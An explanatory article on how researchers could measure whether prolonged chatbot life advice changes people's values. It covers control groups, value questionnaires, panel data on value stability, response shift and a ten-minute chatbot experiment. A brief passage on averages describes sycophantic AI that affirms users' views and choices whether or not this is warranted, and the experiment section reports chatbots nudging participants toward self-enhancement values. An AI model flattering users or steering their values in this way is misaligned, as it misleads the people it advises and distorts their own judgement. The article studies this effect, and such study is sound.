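# Measuring whether months of AI life advice change what people value

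## What goal drift is and what would count as evidence of it

Goal drift is a lasting change in a person's values or life goals, whatever the cause and whether the change is good or bad. (Researchers also use the term for AI agents that stray from an assigned task, which is a separate subject.) People's goals have always drifted because of work, illness, parenthood and the company they keep. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may be a new cause, because many people now ask them which job to take, whether to leave a partner and how to live from day to day. It is hard to tell whether months of such advice change what people want from life, and not just what they do or believe.

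Suppose Irene, a pharmacist in Leeds, is offered a management job in Bristol. She asks a chatbot about it in January and returns two or three times a week to discuss the salary, her parents, and whether she would regret staying. In January she ranks closeness to her family well above getting ahead at work. By July she ranks them the other way round, and her answers to the same questionnaire in both months show the reversal.

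The advice may have caused the change. But Irene also started the Bristol job in April, and a new job with staff and targets could make anyone care more about advancement. She is also half a year older. She may read the questionnaire differently, if "being successful" meant money to her in January and means running a good team in July. Psychologists call this a response shift, a change in how a person understands a question or its scale, which can be mistaken for a change in the thing measured. Or her January answers may have been unusual because she gave them at the end of a bad week, and her July answers are back to normal. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements*, a paper on how to study prolonged chatbot use, that a person's higher-level goals can change a good deal over months through age, personality and surroundings.

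A growing wish to get ahead may also have led Irene to the chatbot, rather than resulting from its advice. Or the conversations may have uncovered a wish she already had. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who treat large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) as authorities on personal questions, cites evidence that people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflect what they preferred beforehand. Talking to a chatbot could similarly help Irene recognize what she already wanted. She would then report different priorities in July because she knows herself better, even though her values had not changed.

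### Values, life goals, preferences, attitudes and behaviour

Irene's case also runs together several things that can change separately.

| Term | Meaning | How it could change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A broad, lasting aim, such as security or achievement, that guides choices across many situations | Irene comes to care more about achievement but turns Bristol down, because her father has fallen ill |
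| Life goal | A particular outcome a person is working towards, such as a career, a marriage or a habit | She drops her plan to own a pharmacy and aims to run a hospital department; achievement matters to her as much as before |
| Preference | A disposition to choose one option over another | She learns that the Bristol post has no weekend shifts, which leaves her free to visit her parents, and now favours it |
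| Attitude | A favourable or unfavourable judgement of some particular thing | She comes to think well of hospital managers and still has no wish to be one |
| Behaviour | What a person does | Her employer in Leeds closes and she moves, wanting exactly what she wanted before |

Only lasting changes in the first two rows count as goal drift. Few adults acquire a new value or lose one altogether. Irene, for example, cared about both family and advancement all along. More often, adults' value priorities change, meaning how much weight they give each value relative to the others.

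Values can't be reliably inferred from behaviour. In the first row, Irene's values change but she stays where she was, and in the last, her behaviour changes but her values don't. Different advice can also lead to the same action while changing values in different ways. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on how people rely on AI advisors, began with 200 everyday dilemmas and kept 18 in which two opposing values favour different options, such as whether to give up a passion for a conventional job. The researchers wrote AI replies that paired each of two recommendations with each of two value-based justifications, so the same recommendation could come with either reason. A chatbot could likewise urge Irene to take the job because she would achieve more there, or because a bigger salary would make her family safer. She might move in both cases, but after six months of one argument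 or the other, she might have quite different ideas about what her work is for, and a researcher who recorded only the move would miss that difference.

Researchers have to measure people's values directly, usually with a questionnaire, because the kinds of questions people ask an AI don't show whether their values have changed. Cheng and colleagues divide personal queries into those aimed at the user's beliefs (what did my manager mean, was I wrong) and those aimed at the user's actions (should I go, write my resignation letter). This is a sensible way to describe what people hand over to an AI, but either kind of query might change Irene's values or leave them alone.

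### The induced shift

Suppose Irene rates the importance of achievement at 3.5 in January and 4.5 in July, on a scale from 1 to 6. If the ratings are sound and the change lasts, her drift is 1.0. How much of it is due to the AI depends on a comparison:

induced shift = (her change with AI advice) − (the change she would have had without it)

If Irene would have reached 4.2 without the advice, because of the new job and the passing months, her change without it is 0.7 and the induced shift is 0.3. The January rating is the same in both cases and cancels, so the induced shift equals her July rating with the advice minus her July rating without it. The induced shift can be negative, and it can occur without visible drift. If Irene would have fallen to 3.0 but the advice kept her at 3.5, the induced shift would be 0.5 even though her rating did not change.

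Irene lives through only one July, so no instrument can measure her score in the counterfactual one. Asking her is not much use, because she would have to report on a life she did not lead, and Cheng and colleagues found that people underestimate how far they already use AI as an oracle. A colleague who never uses chatbots can't stand in for her either, since people who seek advice from AI probably already differed from other people before their first conversation with it. Taking the chatbot away in July would show how she changes from then on, but not what her score would have been without the earlier advice.

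Researchers can estimate the average induced shift across a group, and the standard method is random assignment. They recruit several hundred people who face decisions like Irene's, and a computer randomly picks who gets the AI advice and who goes into a control group without it. The assignment is unrelated to who is about to win a promotion, lose a parent or fall in love, so without the advice both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, apart from chance differences. Researchers can therefore use the control group's average change to estimate how much the advised group would have changed without the advice, which nobody can observe.

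Here is an invented trial with 200 people in each group. Everyone answers the same questions twice, once before any advice begins (the baseline) and again later (the follow-up).

| Group | Importance of achievement at baseline | At six-month follow-up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Control | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| Difference | 0.0 | 0.2 | **+0.2** |

Both groups drifted towards achievement. A study with no control group would have attributed all 0.5 points to the AI, two and a half times the correct estimate. If the control group had also risen by 0.5, the estimated induced shift would have been zero, even if some of the individual stories were dramatic.

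Whether a 0.2-point difference between the groups is large depends on how much people's scores vary. The effect size, d, is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, d is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average person in the advice group would score higher than about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation also lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

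Chance can still affect the estimate. If individual changes also have a standard deviation of 0.8, 200 people per group give a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data) of 0.04 to 0.36. With 50 per group, the interval is −0.11 to 0.51, which includes no effect.

### What randomisation leaves open

Random assignment deals well with ageing and with job changes that would have happened anyway, because these occur equally often in both groups. It deals less well with two of the other rival explanations. Suppose the chatbot persuaded Irene to take the Bristol job and the job then changed her priorities. That change is part of the induced shift, because it would not have happened without the AI, but the job changed what she cares about, not the conversations themselves. Comparing only people who changed jobs does not separate the job's effect from that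 of the conversations, since the advice may have influenced who changed jobs, which would make the movers in the two groups no longer alike. The other explanation is response shift. The difference between groups is unaffected if everyone reads "success" differently after six months, but if talking to a chatbot about careers changed how people read the word, the new reading will look just like a new value.

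The word "without" also needs a precise meaning. Without the chatbot, Irene might have asked her sister, read a careers book or brooded alone, and each alternative gives a different induced shift. Researchers choose the alternative when they choose a control group. Comparing chatbot users with people who get nothing measures the effect of the whole package, including the attention and the hours of reflection. An active control group does something comparable, such as talking to the same AI about hobbies, which leaves the life advice as the main difference. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 200 adults, narrowed the contrast further. Some participants discussed a dilemma with a live chatbot, while the comparison group read a fixed AI-written response to the same dilemma in the same interface. Because both groups saw AI content, the contrast isolates the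 effect of the conversation, but it would miss any effect that the text and the conversation share.

A questionnaire on the last day of advice may measure only a passing mood, and a change that is gone a fortnight later is not drift. Researchers therefore need to test both groups again some time after the advice has stopped. No natural cut-off separates a lasting change from a passing one, so they have to specify one in advance. Long studies also lose participants, and this attrition undoes the benefit of random assignment if those who leave one group differ from those who leave the other. Mitchell and colleagues list attrition among the main weaknesses of controlled trials, together with short duration and people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is logging their chats. Observational studies of ordinary use avoid much of the artificiality, but they cannot establish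 cause.

### Averages that hide large changes

If the AI raises the importance of achievement by 0.6 points for half the people in the advice group and lowers it by 0.6 for the other half, the average induced shift is zero. Readers given only the average would conclude that the advice did nothing, although it moved every person in the group by three-quarters of a standard deviation.

Advice could realistically push people's values in opposite directions and leave the mean unchanged. Cheng and colleagues observe that an LLM, unlike a traditional oracle, may reinforce whatever the person asking already leans towards. Sycophantic AI, which tends to affirm users' views and choices whether or not this is warranted, could make ambitious people more ambitious and home-loving people more home-loving. A wider spread of changes in the advice group would be one clue. If changes in the control group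 have a standard deviation of 0.8, adding unrelated pushes of 0.6 up or down raises it to 1.0 in the advice group. A better test is to record at baseline which way each person leans and to state beforehand that the two groups will be analysed separately. Even then, the results are averages for smaller groups and cannot show how much the advice changed Irene's own values.

### How many people ask AI for personal advice

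Opinium polled 2,000 adults in Britain for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which released the figures in October 2026. The poll found that 21% of adults and 42% of Generation Z adults use chatbots for personal guidance, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adult internet users had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months, including people who only wanted amusement. Among these users, 39% had used AI to think about their career or education, which is about one in ten online adults. The true share is probably higher, because the pollsters asked only this group about that use.

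Cheng and colleagues analysed 68,000 prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and found that oracle-style use rose between 2023 and 2026.

All this makes the question more pressing and the experiment harder, because a control group drawn from the general public will include people who consult a chatbot for advice anyway. If 21% of the controls in the invented trial did so, and were affected as much as the people given the trial's chatbot, the expected difference would shrink from 0.2 points to about 0.16. General use is even more common. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

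## How values are measured and how much they change without AI

Psychologists who study values mostly use a theory that Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992. Schwartz derives values from three needs that all humans share: to stay alive, to get along with other people and to help their group survive. If he is right, people everywhere should recognise the same values and differ mainly in how they rank them.

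### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. For example, someone who goes rock climbing can get both excitement and pleasure from it. Values on opposite sides conflict, so the climber gives up some safety. The original theory divided the circle into ten values, and the current one has 19. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the values blend into one another, so researchers can divide the circle into as many parts as they find useful. A common division has four groups.

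| Group | Values in it | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power over people; power over money and resources | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Being dependable and caring towards people close to one; tolerance; equality and justice for everyone; protecting nature | Self-enhancement |
| Openness to change | Thinking for oneself; acting as one chooses; excitement and novelty | Conservation |
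| Conservation | Personal safety; a stable society; tradition; keeping rules; not upsetting others | Openness to change |

The remaining three values sit on the borders between groups. They are hedonism (pleasure), face (protecting one's public image) and humility.

Irene's two priorities, closeness to her family and getting ahead at work, belong to opposite groups. The theory therefore predicts that when one becomes more important to her, the other will usually become less important. Her answers followed this pattern between January and July.

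The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person in one sentence, such as somebody who cares about enjoying herself (hedonism) or somebody who tries never to irritate other people (a form of conformity). Respondents mark how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The word "values" never appears, which helps people who have never put their own values into words. Most people finish in four to eight minutes, so researchers can easily repeat the questionnaire. *Deflecting the Value Compass* used it before and after a short chatbot conversation.

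The score for a value is the average of its three answers. Researchers then usually subtract the person's average across all 57 items, a step called centring. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues did the same with related questionnaires in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, because some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. If Irene answers the achievement items 3, 3 and 4 in January and 4, 4 and 5 in July, her score rises from 3.3 to 4.3. But if her average across the questionnaire also rises, from 4.0 to 4.8, her centred score goes only from −0.7 to −0.5, because most of the one-point rise came from marking everything higher. Centring also makes the scores relative, so if a chatbot led people to care more about everything by the same amount, their centred scores would not change.

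Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most of them. Reliability here means how well the three items for a value agree with each other, normally scored from 0 to 1. Schwartz reports an average of 0.72.

A reliability of 0.72 is good enough for comparing groups but poor for judging one person. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as in the invented trial, the typical error in a single score is 0.8 × √(1 − 0.72), or about 0.42 points. The error in the difference between two scores is √2 times that, or about 0.6 points. About one person in twenty whose values had not changed would show a change of 1.2 points or more, so Irene's one-point rise could be noise. For the average change across 200 people, the error is only about 0.04 points.

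### What life-goal measures add

The PVQ-RR can't detect a switch between two life goals that serve the same value, such as Irene's possible switch from owning a pharmacy to running a hospital department.

Some life-goal questionnaires use a fixed list. The Aspiration Index, by the psychologists Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan, asks people how important it is to them to be rich or famous, have close relationships or help their community, and how likely they think they are to achieve these goals. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, which followed 864 American adults through four yearly surveys, included a scale of financial aspirations. Fixed lists make people easy to compare, but "being financially successful" is still nearly as broad as a value, and no such list would include a goal as specific as Irene's, which concerns her hospital department.

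Other methods, such as Robert Emmons's "personal strivings" and Brian Little's "personal projects", ask people to list what they are currently trying to do and rate each goal, for instance on their commitment and progress. These methods would record the hospital plan, how seriously Irene takes it and whether it clashes with her wish to live near her parents. The answers take more work to compare. Irene may describe an old goal in new words, particularly if she has picked up a chatbot's vocabulary, so the people who code the answers should not know who received AI advice.

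Goals also disappear from such lists because people achieve them. Irene would drop "Get a management job" from her list in April, when she starts one, but that isn't goal drift. At follow-up, researchers should show people their original goals and ask whether they have achieved, postponed, replaced or abandoned each one.

### How far values move over several years

Researchers who follow the same people for years usually report mean change, how far the group's average rises or falls, and rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times. A correlation of 1 means that everyone has kept their place relative to the others, and 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second. Either measure can change without the other. For example, if everyone gains half a point, the mean rises but the rank order stays the same.

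In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave 270 people aged 20 to 28 an earlier version of the questionnaire, and repeated it after four and eight years. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the second four. Without any advice from chatbots, participants on average came to care more about conservation (which includes security and tradition), self-transcendence (which includes concern for other people) and power, and less about achievement, while openness to change stayed equally important to them.

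Even a correlation of 0.69 probably overstates how much individuals changed. The older versions of the questionnaire have average reliabilities of about 0.6, according to Schwartz's comparison, and random error alone lowers the correlation between two scores well below 1. Some of the apparent change must therefore be noise. But some of it was real, because when a value gained importance, its neighbours on the circle tended to gain too and its opposites to lose, a pattern random error would not produce. AI studies can use the same check. If achievement rises after months of advice while power, its neighbour, doesn't change and caring for others doesn't fall, something may be wrong with the achievement items.

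Older adults appear to be at least as steady. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed a national sample of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found that their value priorities were highly stable. The exception was conservation values among women, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined. Teenagers' values are much less stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues) measured all 19 values in 465 students between the ages of 15 and 18, and found three-year stability of 0.30 to 0.56. A trial that recruited school leavers would therefore see far more value change unrelated to AI advice than one that recruited people in their forties.

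A study without a control group has to show that an AI effect is larger or faster than this ordinary movement. Random assignment cancels the movement out on average, but the movement still makes the estimate less precise. Given the panel's standard deviation of 0.8 and stability of 0.69, individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.69)), or about 0.63, compared with the 0.8 assumed in the invented trial. Using 0.63 would narrow the trial's 95% confidence interval from 0.04–0.36 to about 0.08–0.32.

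Panel studies offer less support for short trials. Bardi and colleagues note that earlier research found meaningful changes in values when measurements were at least nine months apart, but a less clear pattern of change over three months.

### Do people choose jobs that fit their values, or do jobs change them?

Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) contrast the view that people's values stay much the same through adulthood with the view that they keep changing in response to events. A new job is an obvious event to study, but its effect is hard to isolate because people choose their jobs. Police officers who care a lot about rules may have joined the police for that reason (self-selection), or working in the police may have taught them to care (socialisation).

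Bardi and colleagues looked for both in three groups of people who had just begun something new. The first were police recruits in England, who answered a values questionnaire in their second week and again nine months later. In the second week they had done little more than take an oath and receive a uniform, yet they already valued conformity and power more, and independence less, than other British adults of their age. By the second questionnaire they had gone out with experienced officers and made arrests, but none of their ten values had changed significantly on average. Only 39 recruits answered both times, which is enough to detect a change of half a standard deviation but too few to rule out a change of a quarter of one.

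The correlation between the recruits' security scores on the two occasions was only 0.12, although the average barely changed. Bardi and colleagues suggest that police work may make some people care more about safety and others less. Such opposite changes would cancel out in the average, but with 39 people the low correlation could be due to chance.

The second study followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students for two years. Here too, students' values fitted their choice of subject from the start, with psychology students caring more about other people's welfare and business students more about power. To check that the first weeks of university had not caused the difference, the researchers surveyed 107 school pupils who were fairly or completely sure which of the two subjects they would study, and found the same difference 8 to 11 months before the pupils were due to begin.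 Over the degree, neither group moved on average towards the values of its profession. Psychology students who were considering management by their third year had come to value power more, but it is unclear from the study whether the career plan or the change in values came first.

Only the third group, Polish migrants to Britain, clearly changed. Within three months of arriving, their values already differed from those of people in Poland, mostly in the direction of British values. Over the next 18 months, the overall gap between their values and those of British people of similar age shrank by about half on the study's measure. Bardi and colleagues argue that the migrants' values changed because moving country changes a person's work, friends, home and language all at once. Someone who changes only jobs can still pursue their old values at home and at weekends.

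The migrants' scores help to show how large an AI effect might plausibly be. Taken individually, only two of the ten values changed significantly. Independence rose by 0.25 points and power by 0.31, each roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The invented trial's effect, 0.25 standard deviations after six months of chatbot advice, would be nearly as large as the change migrants showed after a year and a half in a new country. The comparison is rough because the study had no control group of Poles who stayed at home, and the analysis covers only 151 of the 418 people who began it. Still, an effect of that size from conversation alone would be a reason to check carefully for errors.

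AI advice that leads to a new job raises the same question. If the chatbot's users who move into competitive jobs turn out to be ambitious, they may have been ambitious all along. Random assignment deals with that, provided researchers compare everyone assigned to advice with everyone assigned to the control group. As with Irene's move to Bristol, a change that comes through the job still counts towards the induced shift, but analysts may be tempted to "adjust for" the job as a separate cause. Here is what could happen, with 200 people in each group:

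| | AI advice | Control |
|---|---|---|
| People who take a new job | 60 | 30 |
| Effect of a new job on achievement | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Other effects of the conversations | 0 | 0 |
| Average change in the whole group | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Average change among people who moved | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Average change among people who stayed | 0 | 0 |

The AI caused an average shift of 0.06 points, because it led 30 extra people into jobs that then changed them. An analyst who compared movers with movers and stayers with stayers would find no difference and conclude that the advice was harmless. Adjusting for job moves can also create a false effect. If the control group's 30 movers are all very ambitious and the advice group's 60 include people the chatbot persuaded to move, the advised movers will look less ambitious on average, as if the advice had reduced their ambition.

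It is reasonable to ask next how much of the effect came through changing jobs, but answering that requires further assumptions about who changes jobs and why. It also requires later measurement, because a new job can only affect people's values this way after they have applied, started and settled in. A trial that measures values on the last day of advice would miss most of this effect.

### What happens when researchers try to change values

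Looking for an AI effect is worthwhile only if adults' values can change. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments that tried to change values, most of them with undergraduates. The experiments generally found changes, and the effects were small to medium where they reported a size. The reviewers warn that journals may not have published experiments that failed to change values.

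Experiments have used very different methods to change how people rate their values. One British experiment asked students to rank their values, then showed them an invented ranking, attributed to their peers, that put one group of values at the top. The students read a short essay in favour of those values and wrote about why their peers might hold them. They then rated the promoted values higher and the opposite ones lower, as the circle predicts. In other experiments, students listed their reasons for thinking that values such as helpfulness or equality mattered or didn't, and that alone raised their ratings. The proposed explanation is that most people have never had to defend values that everyone around them shares, so they have few arguments ready and their views shift once they look for some. Chatbots often ask people why something matters to them, so a conversation could change ratings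 even if the chatbot recommends nothing.

*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) provides the best evidence that a short exercise can have effects that last for weeks. Students spent 30 minutes on tasks about benevolence, which means caring for people close to you. They read about the benefits of helping others, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one such occasion and wrote an essay to persuade others that helping matters. A control group did similar exercises about whether personality can change. Benevolence ratings rose in both an American and an Israeli experiment, and in the Israeli one the students were also more willing to volunteer. In a third experiment, the increase was still present four weeks later, and Russo and colleagues give its size as d = 0.43. That experiment had 29 students in each group, so the true figure could be much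 smaller or larger.

Russo and colleagues found only one other experiment with a later follow-up. People in Japan imagined how it would feel to fulfil each value, then rated their values. Ratings rose immediately, but three months later only three were still higher: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Even these results are doubtful, because Japanese politicians were talking a lot about justice and order at the time. In the only experiment that lasted for months, people were confined to a sealed habitat for 180 days. Their values changed a lot, but there were only four participants and no control group.

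Some older studies followed people for longer, but the review leaves them out because it starts in 1992. In the late 1960s the American psychologist Milton Rokeach asked students to rank a list of values and then showed them that other students had put freedom near the top and equality much lower. He suggested that such people cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. More than a year later, students who had been through this still ranked equality higher than a control group did. They were also more likely to respond to a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation.

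Critics replied that Rokeach had made it obvious which answer was the good one, so students may have learned what to say without changing what they valued. The NAACP letter is a partial answer, since it did not look like part of the experiment. The same criticism applies to nearly all of these studies, including the benevolence exercise, where people spent half an hour arguing for a value and then rated it. Life advice from a chatbot rarely sets out to promote one value, but it may go on for months, and Russo and colleagues think that gradual, repeated experience is more likely to produce lasting change than a single session.

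### When the questionnaire stops measuring the same thing

Every study described so far assumes that an answer means the same thing each time. One way this assumption can fail is called response shift. In January, Irene reads a questionnaire item about someone who wants to be very successful and marks 4, "moderately like me", thinking of her colleagues at the pharmacy. By July she works among people who answer email at midnight, so she pictures a more driven person when she reads the item and marks 3, even though she cares about success as much as before.

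In a then-test, researchers ask her in July to rate her January self again, using her present understanding of the item. If she now gives her January self a 3 as well, the fall from 4 to 3 was a response shift. But people may misremember their past selves to fit a story about how they have changed. A second test avoids this problem by having everyone rate the same fictional people in both months. Researchers might describe a nurse who gives up most Saturdays to study for promotion, and ask how much success matters to her. The description stays the same, so if the advice group's ratings of her change and the control group's don't, the advice has changed how people use the scale.

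Measurement invariance is the statistical version of the same concern: whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way at each wave, or in each group. Researchers test it with a model in which each answer depends on the underlying value:

answer = starting level + weight × value + noise

The starting level is how high people tend to rate an item regardless of their values, and the weight is how strongly the item reflects the value it measures. Invariance has three degrees.

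| Degree | What must be the same | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the weights | How values relate to each other and to other things |
| Scalar | Also the starting levels | Average scores |

A trial of AI advice compares averages, so it needs scalar invariance. Imagine that a chatbot often compliments people by calling them "ambitious". One of the three achievement items uses a similar word, and people in the advice group now mark it 0.6 points higher, even though they care about achievement no more than before. Their average over the three items rises by 0.2, which is the whole effect in the invented trial.

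To test for this, researchers fit the model twice, once letting the starting levels differ between waves and groups and once forcing them to be equal. If the second version fits clearly worse, at least one item's starting level differs between waves or groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch allow the comparative fit index, a common measure of fit with a maximum of 1, to change by no more than 0.01, and they set similar limits for other measures. Researchers can then find the item responsible and check whether the effect remains without it.

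Across their 49 cultural groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric invariance for almost all the values. They had not expected scalar invariance, which studies with so many groups rarely achieve. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes the same problem with a 21-item version of the questionnaire and warns that comparing countries' average scores may not be meaningful. Invariance is more likely when one group of people answers in one language a few months apart, but researchers running a trial would still have to test for it in their own data.

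The test catches the "ambitious" item because that item moves and the other two don't. It would miss the problem if the advice changed how people read all three items by the same amount, because the model would still fit well and show a rise in achievement. Only evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as the ratings of the fictional nurse, could then reveal the mistake.

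## A ten-minute conversation that briefly moved value scores

*Deflecting the Value Compass*, by Hasibur Rahman, Malak Sadek and Smit Desai, tests whether an ordinary chatbot conversation changes people's answers to a values questionnaire. It shows that value scores can rise and fall within minutes, which matters to anyone planning a longer trial. Each session lasted about half an hour, so the experiment can't detect goal drift.

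The 200 American participants went through three rounds. In each round they read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and then filled in a values questionnaire. In every dilemma, someone's own interests conflicted with their ties to other people. One dilemma resembled Irene's. Someone had been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner liked the city they lived in. In the second, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who was the main carer for a younger sibling with a learning disability had signed a tenancy agreement two hours away.

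The procedure differed between groups only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 people each) for up to ten minutes. The prompt named no values and instructed the models to help people reason without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The 50 people in the control group instead read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations in the post. Nobody used AI in the first or third round. Participants knew the study was about advice-giving and AI, but not that it measured changes in their values.

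### How the researchers scored values

People who answer the same 57 items three times in half an hour may remember their earlier answers. Rahman and colleagues therefore split the PVQ-RR into three forms of 19 items, one per value, and gave each person a different form in each round. A single item is a poor measure of a value, so they scored only the four broad groups of values. Each form had four items for openness to change (including hedonism), three for self-enhancement, five for conservation and five for self-transcendence. The remaining two items, on face and humility, counted only towards the person's overall average.

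In a preliminary study of 100 people, group scores from the short forms correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire. But the forms' average scores differed by as much as 0.37 points, about the size of the effect the experiment later found. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a change of form could therefore have looked like a change in values. The researchers varied the order of the forms and adjusted for the differences.

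Their main outcome was a personal-focus score:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

The multipliers are the numbers of items, so the score is the average of the seven personal items minus the average of the ten social ones. Zero means the person gives both sides equal weight. The researchers first centred the group scores on each person's average over all 19 items.

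Here are the answers of an invented participant who, in the second round, rates each self-enhancement item one point higher and changes nothing else.

| | Items | Round 1 average | Centred | Round 2 average | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | −0.16 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | −0.16 |
| Conservation | 5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | −0.16 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | 4.6 | +0.6 | 4.6 | +0.44 |
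| Face and humility | 2 | 4.0 | – | 4.0 | – |
| All items | 19 | 4.0 | | 4.16 | |

In the first round, the personal side is (4 × 0 + 3 × −1.0) ÷ 7 = −0.43 and the social side is (5 × 0 + 5 × 0.6) ÷ 10 = 0.30. The score is −0.43 − 0.30 = −0.73, so social values come first. In the second round, the score is −0.30, a rise of 0.43.

The researchers then subtracted the control group's change since the first round from each chat group's change, as in the invented trial of achievement scores.

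### The shift and its disappearance

All four groups started on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini (effect sizes of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). One round later, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08.

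With 50 people per group, each of these estimates has a margin of error of about 0.26 points, so the immediate shift is probably real but its size is uncertain. The results for the three chatbots are also not fully independent, because all three are compared with the same control group. If those 50 people happened to score unusually low in the second round, all three estimated effects would be too large. The margin of error applies to the third round too, so a remaining effect of 0.2 points is possible.

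Between the second and third rounds, the chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's rose by 0.11. The chat groups' scores did not fall all the way back to their starting level. About a third of the narrowing between the groups came from the control group, which moved towards personal focus without having talked to an AI.

The size of the immediate shift is a reason for caution. Self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group, while power, one part of self-enhancement, rose by 0.31 points among the Polish migrants over 18 months. The measures differ, but it's hard to believe that discussing a stranger's problem for ten minutes changes what people want from life more than emigrating does. It's more likely that the two studies measured different kinds of change.

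### What centring does to the result

Self-enhancement accounted for the shift. Centred self-transcendence also fell, but that doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots made people care less about others. When one group of values rises, the person's overall average rises with it, and every other group falls relative to that average. The invented participant's centred self-transcendence dropped from 0.60 to 0.44 although she gave the same answers about other people.

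Participants mostly reported caring more about success and power, not less about other people. Uncentred scores are the way to check for a real fall in self-transcendence, and they changed little, by between −0.01 and −0.20. A real fall would not have been surprising, because the value circle predicts one and Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues found one in an experiment in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*.

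The personal-focus score doesn't have this problem, because the person's average is subtracted from both sides and cancels out. The uncentred averages in the table give the same −0.73 and −0.30. But the score is still relative, so it can't show which side moved.

The overall average that centring removes may reflect more than how a person uses the rating scale. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that people who rate many values highly may be guided more by values in general. The overall average rose by 0.07 to 0.26 points in the chat groups. Participants may have used the scale slightly differently, or they may have felt that values in general mattered more. A trial of AI advice should report both centred and uncentred scores.

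### A later change in how much people differed

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether conversation made people's values more alike. Suppose two people both put self-transcendence first and self-enhancement last. One averages 6 on self-transcendence and 1 on self-enhancement, while the other averages 4.5 and 3.5. Their profiles have the same direction but different strengths.

By the third round, people in the chat groups had become more alike in strength than people in the control group. The difference was 39% of the variation in strength at the start. The researchers found no such narrowing in direction, so there is no sign that people were converging on one ranking of values.

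This result is harder to interpret than the main one. The researchers found no clear narrowing straight after the conversations, when an effect of the AI should have been strongest. About half of the difference in overall spread arose because the control group became more varied. The result needs replicating, but it's a useful warning that a group's members can remain more alike even after its average returns to normal.

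### What else could explain the shift

The second round lasted a median of 3.7 minutes longer for the chat groups than for the reading groups, and chat participants had to type at least five messages unless they reached the ten-minute limit. Just listing reasons can change how people rate a value, so a few more minutes of thought might have been enough to shift the scores. The length of the AI's replies doesn't seem to matter, since people who received more words did not shift more. To separate the effect of thinking time from the effect of the AI, researchers would need a control group that spends the same time typing answers to fixed questions.

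The two groups also saw different material. The control text only restated the post, whereas a live model could raise new points or dwell on some of the old ones. A chatbot can refuse to recommend the job and still spend most of the conversation on careers. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects the individualistic, Western outlook that other researchers have found in chatbots' output. That would explain why three companies' models moved people in nearly the same direction. Testing this would require measuring which values came up in each conversation and whether they predicted the participant's shift.

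Participants' advice shared more words with their own conversation than with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The difference was 5 to 7 percentage points of the advice's distinct content words. People may have adopted the chatbot's phrasing, written it into their advice and then answered the questionnaire in line with what they had just written. However, the amount of borrowing did not explain whose scores shifted. The researchers also did not score which side the advice took, so it's unclear whether anyone recommended the job because of the conversation.

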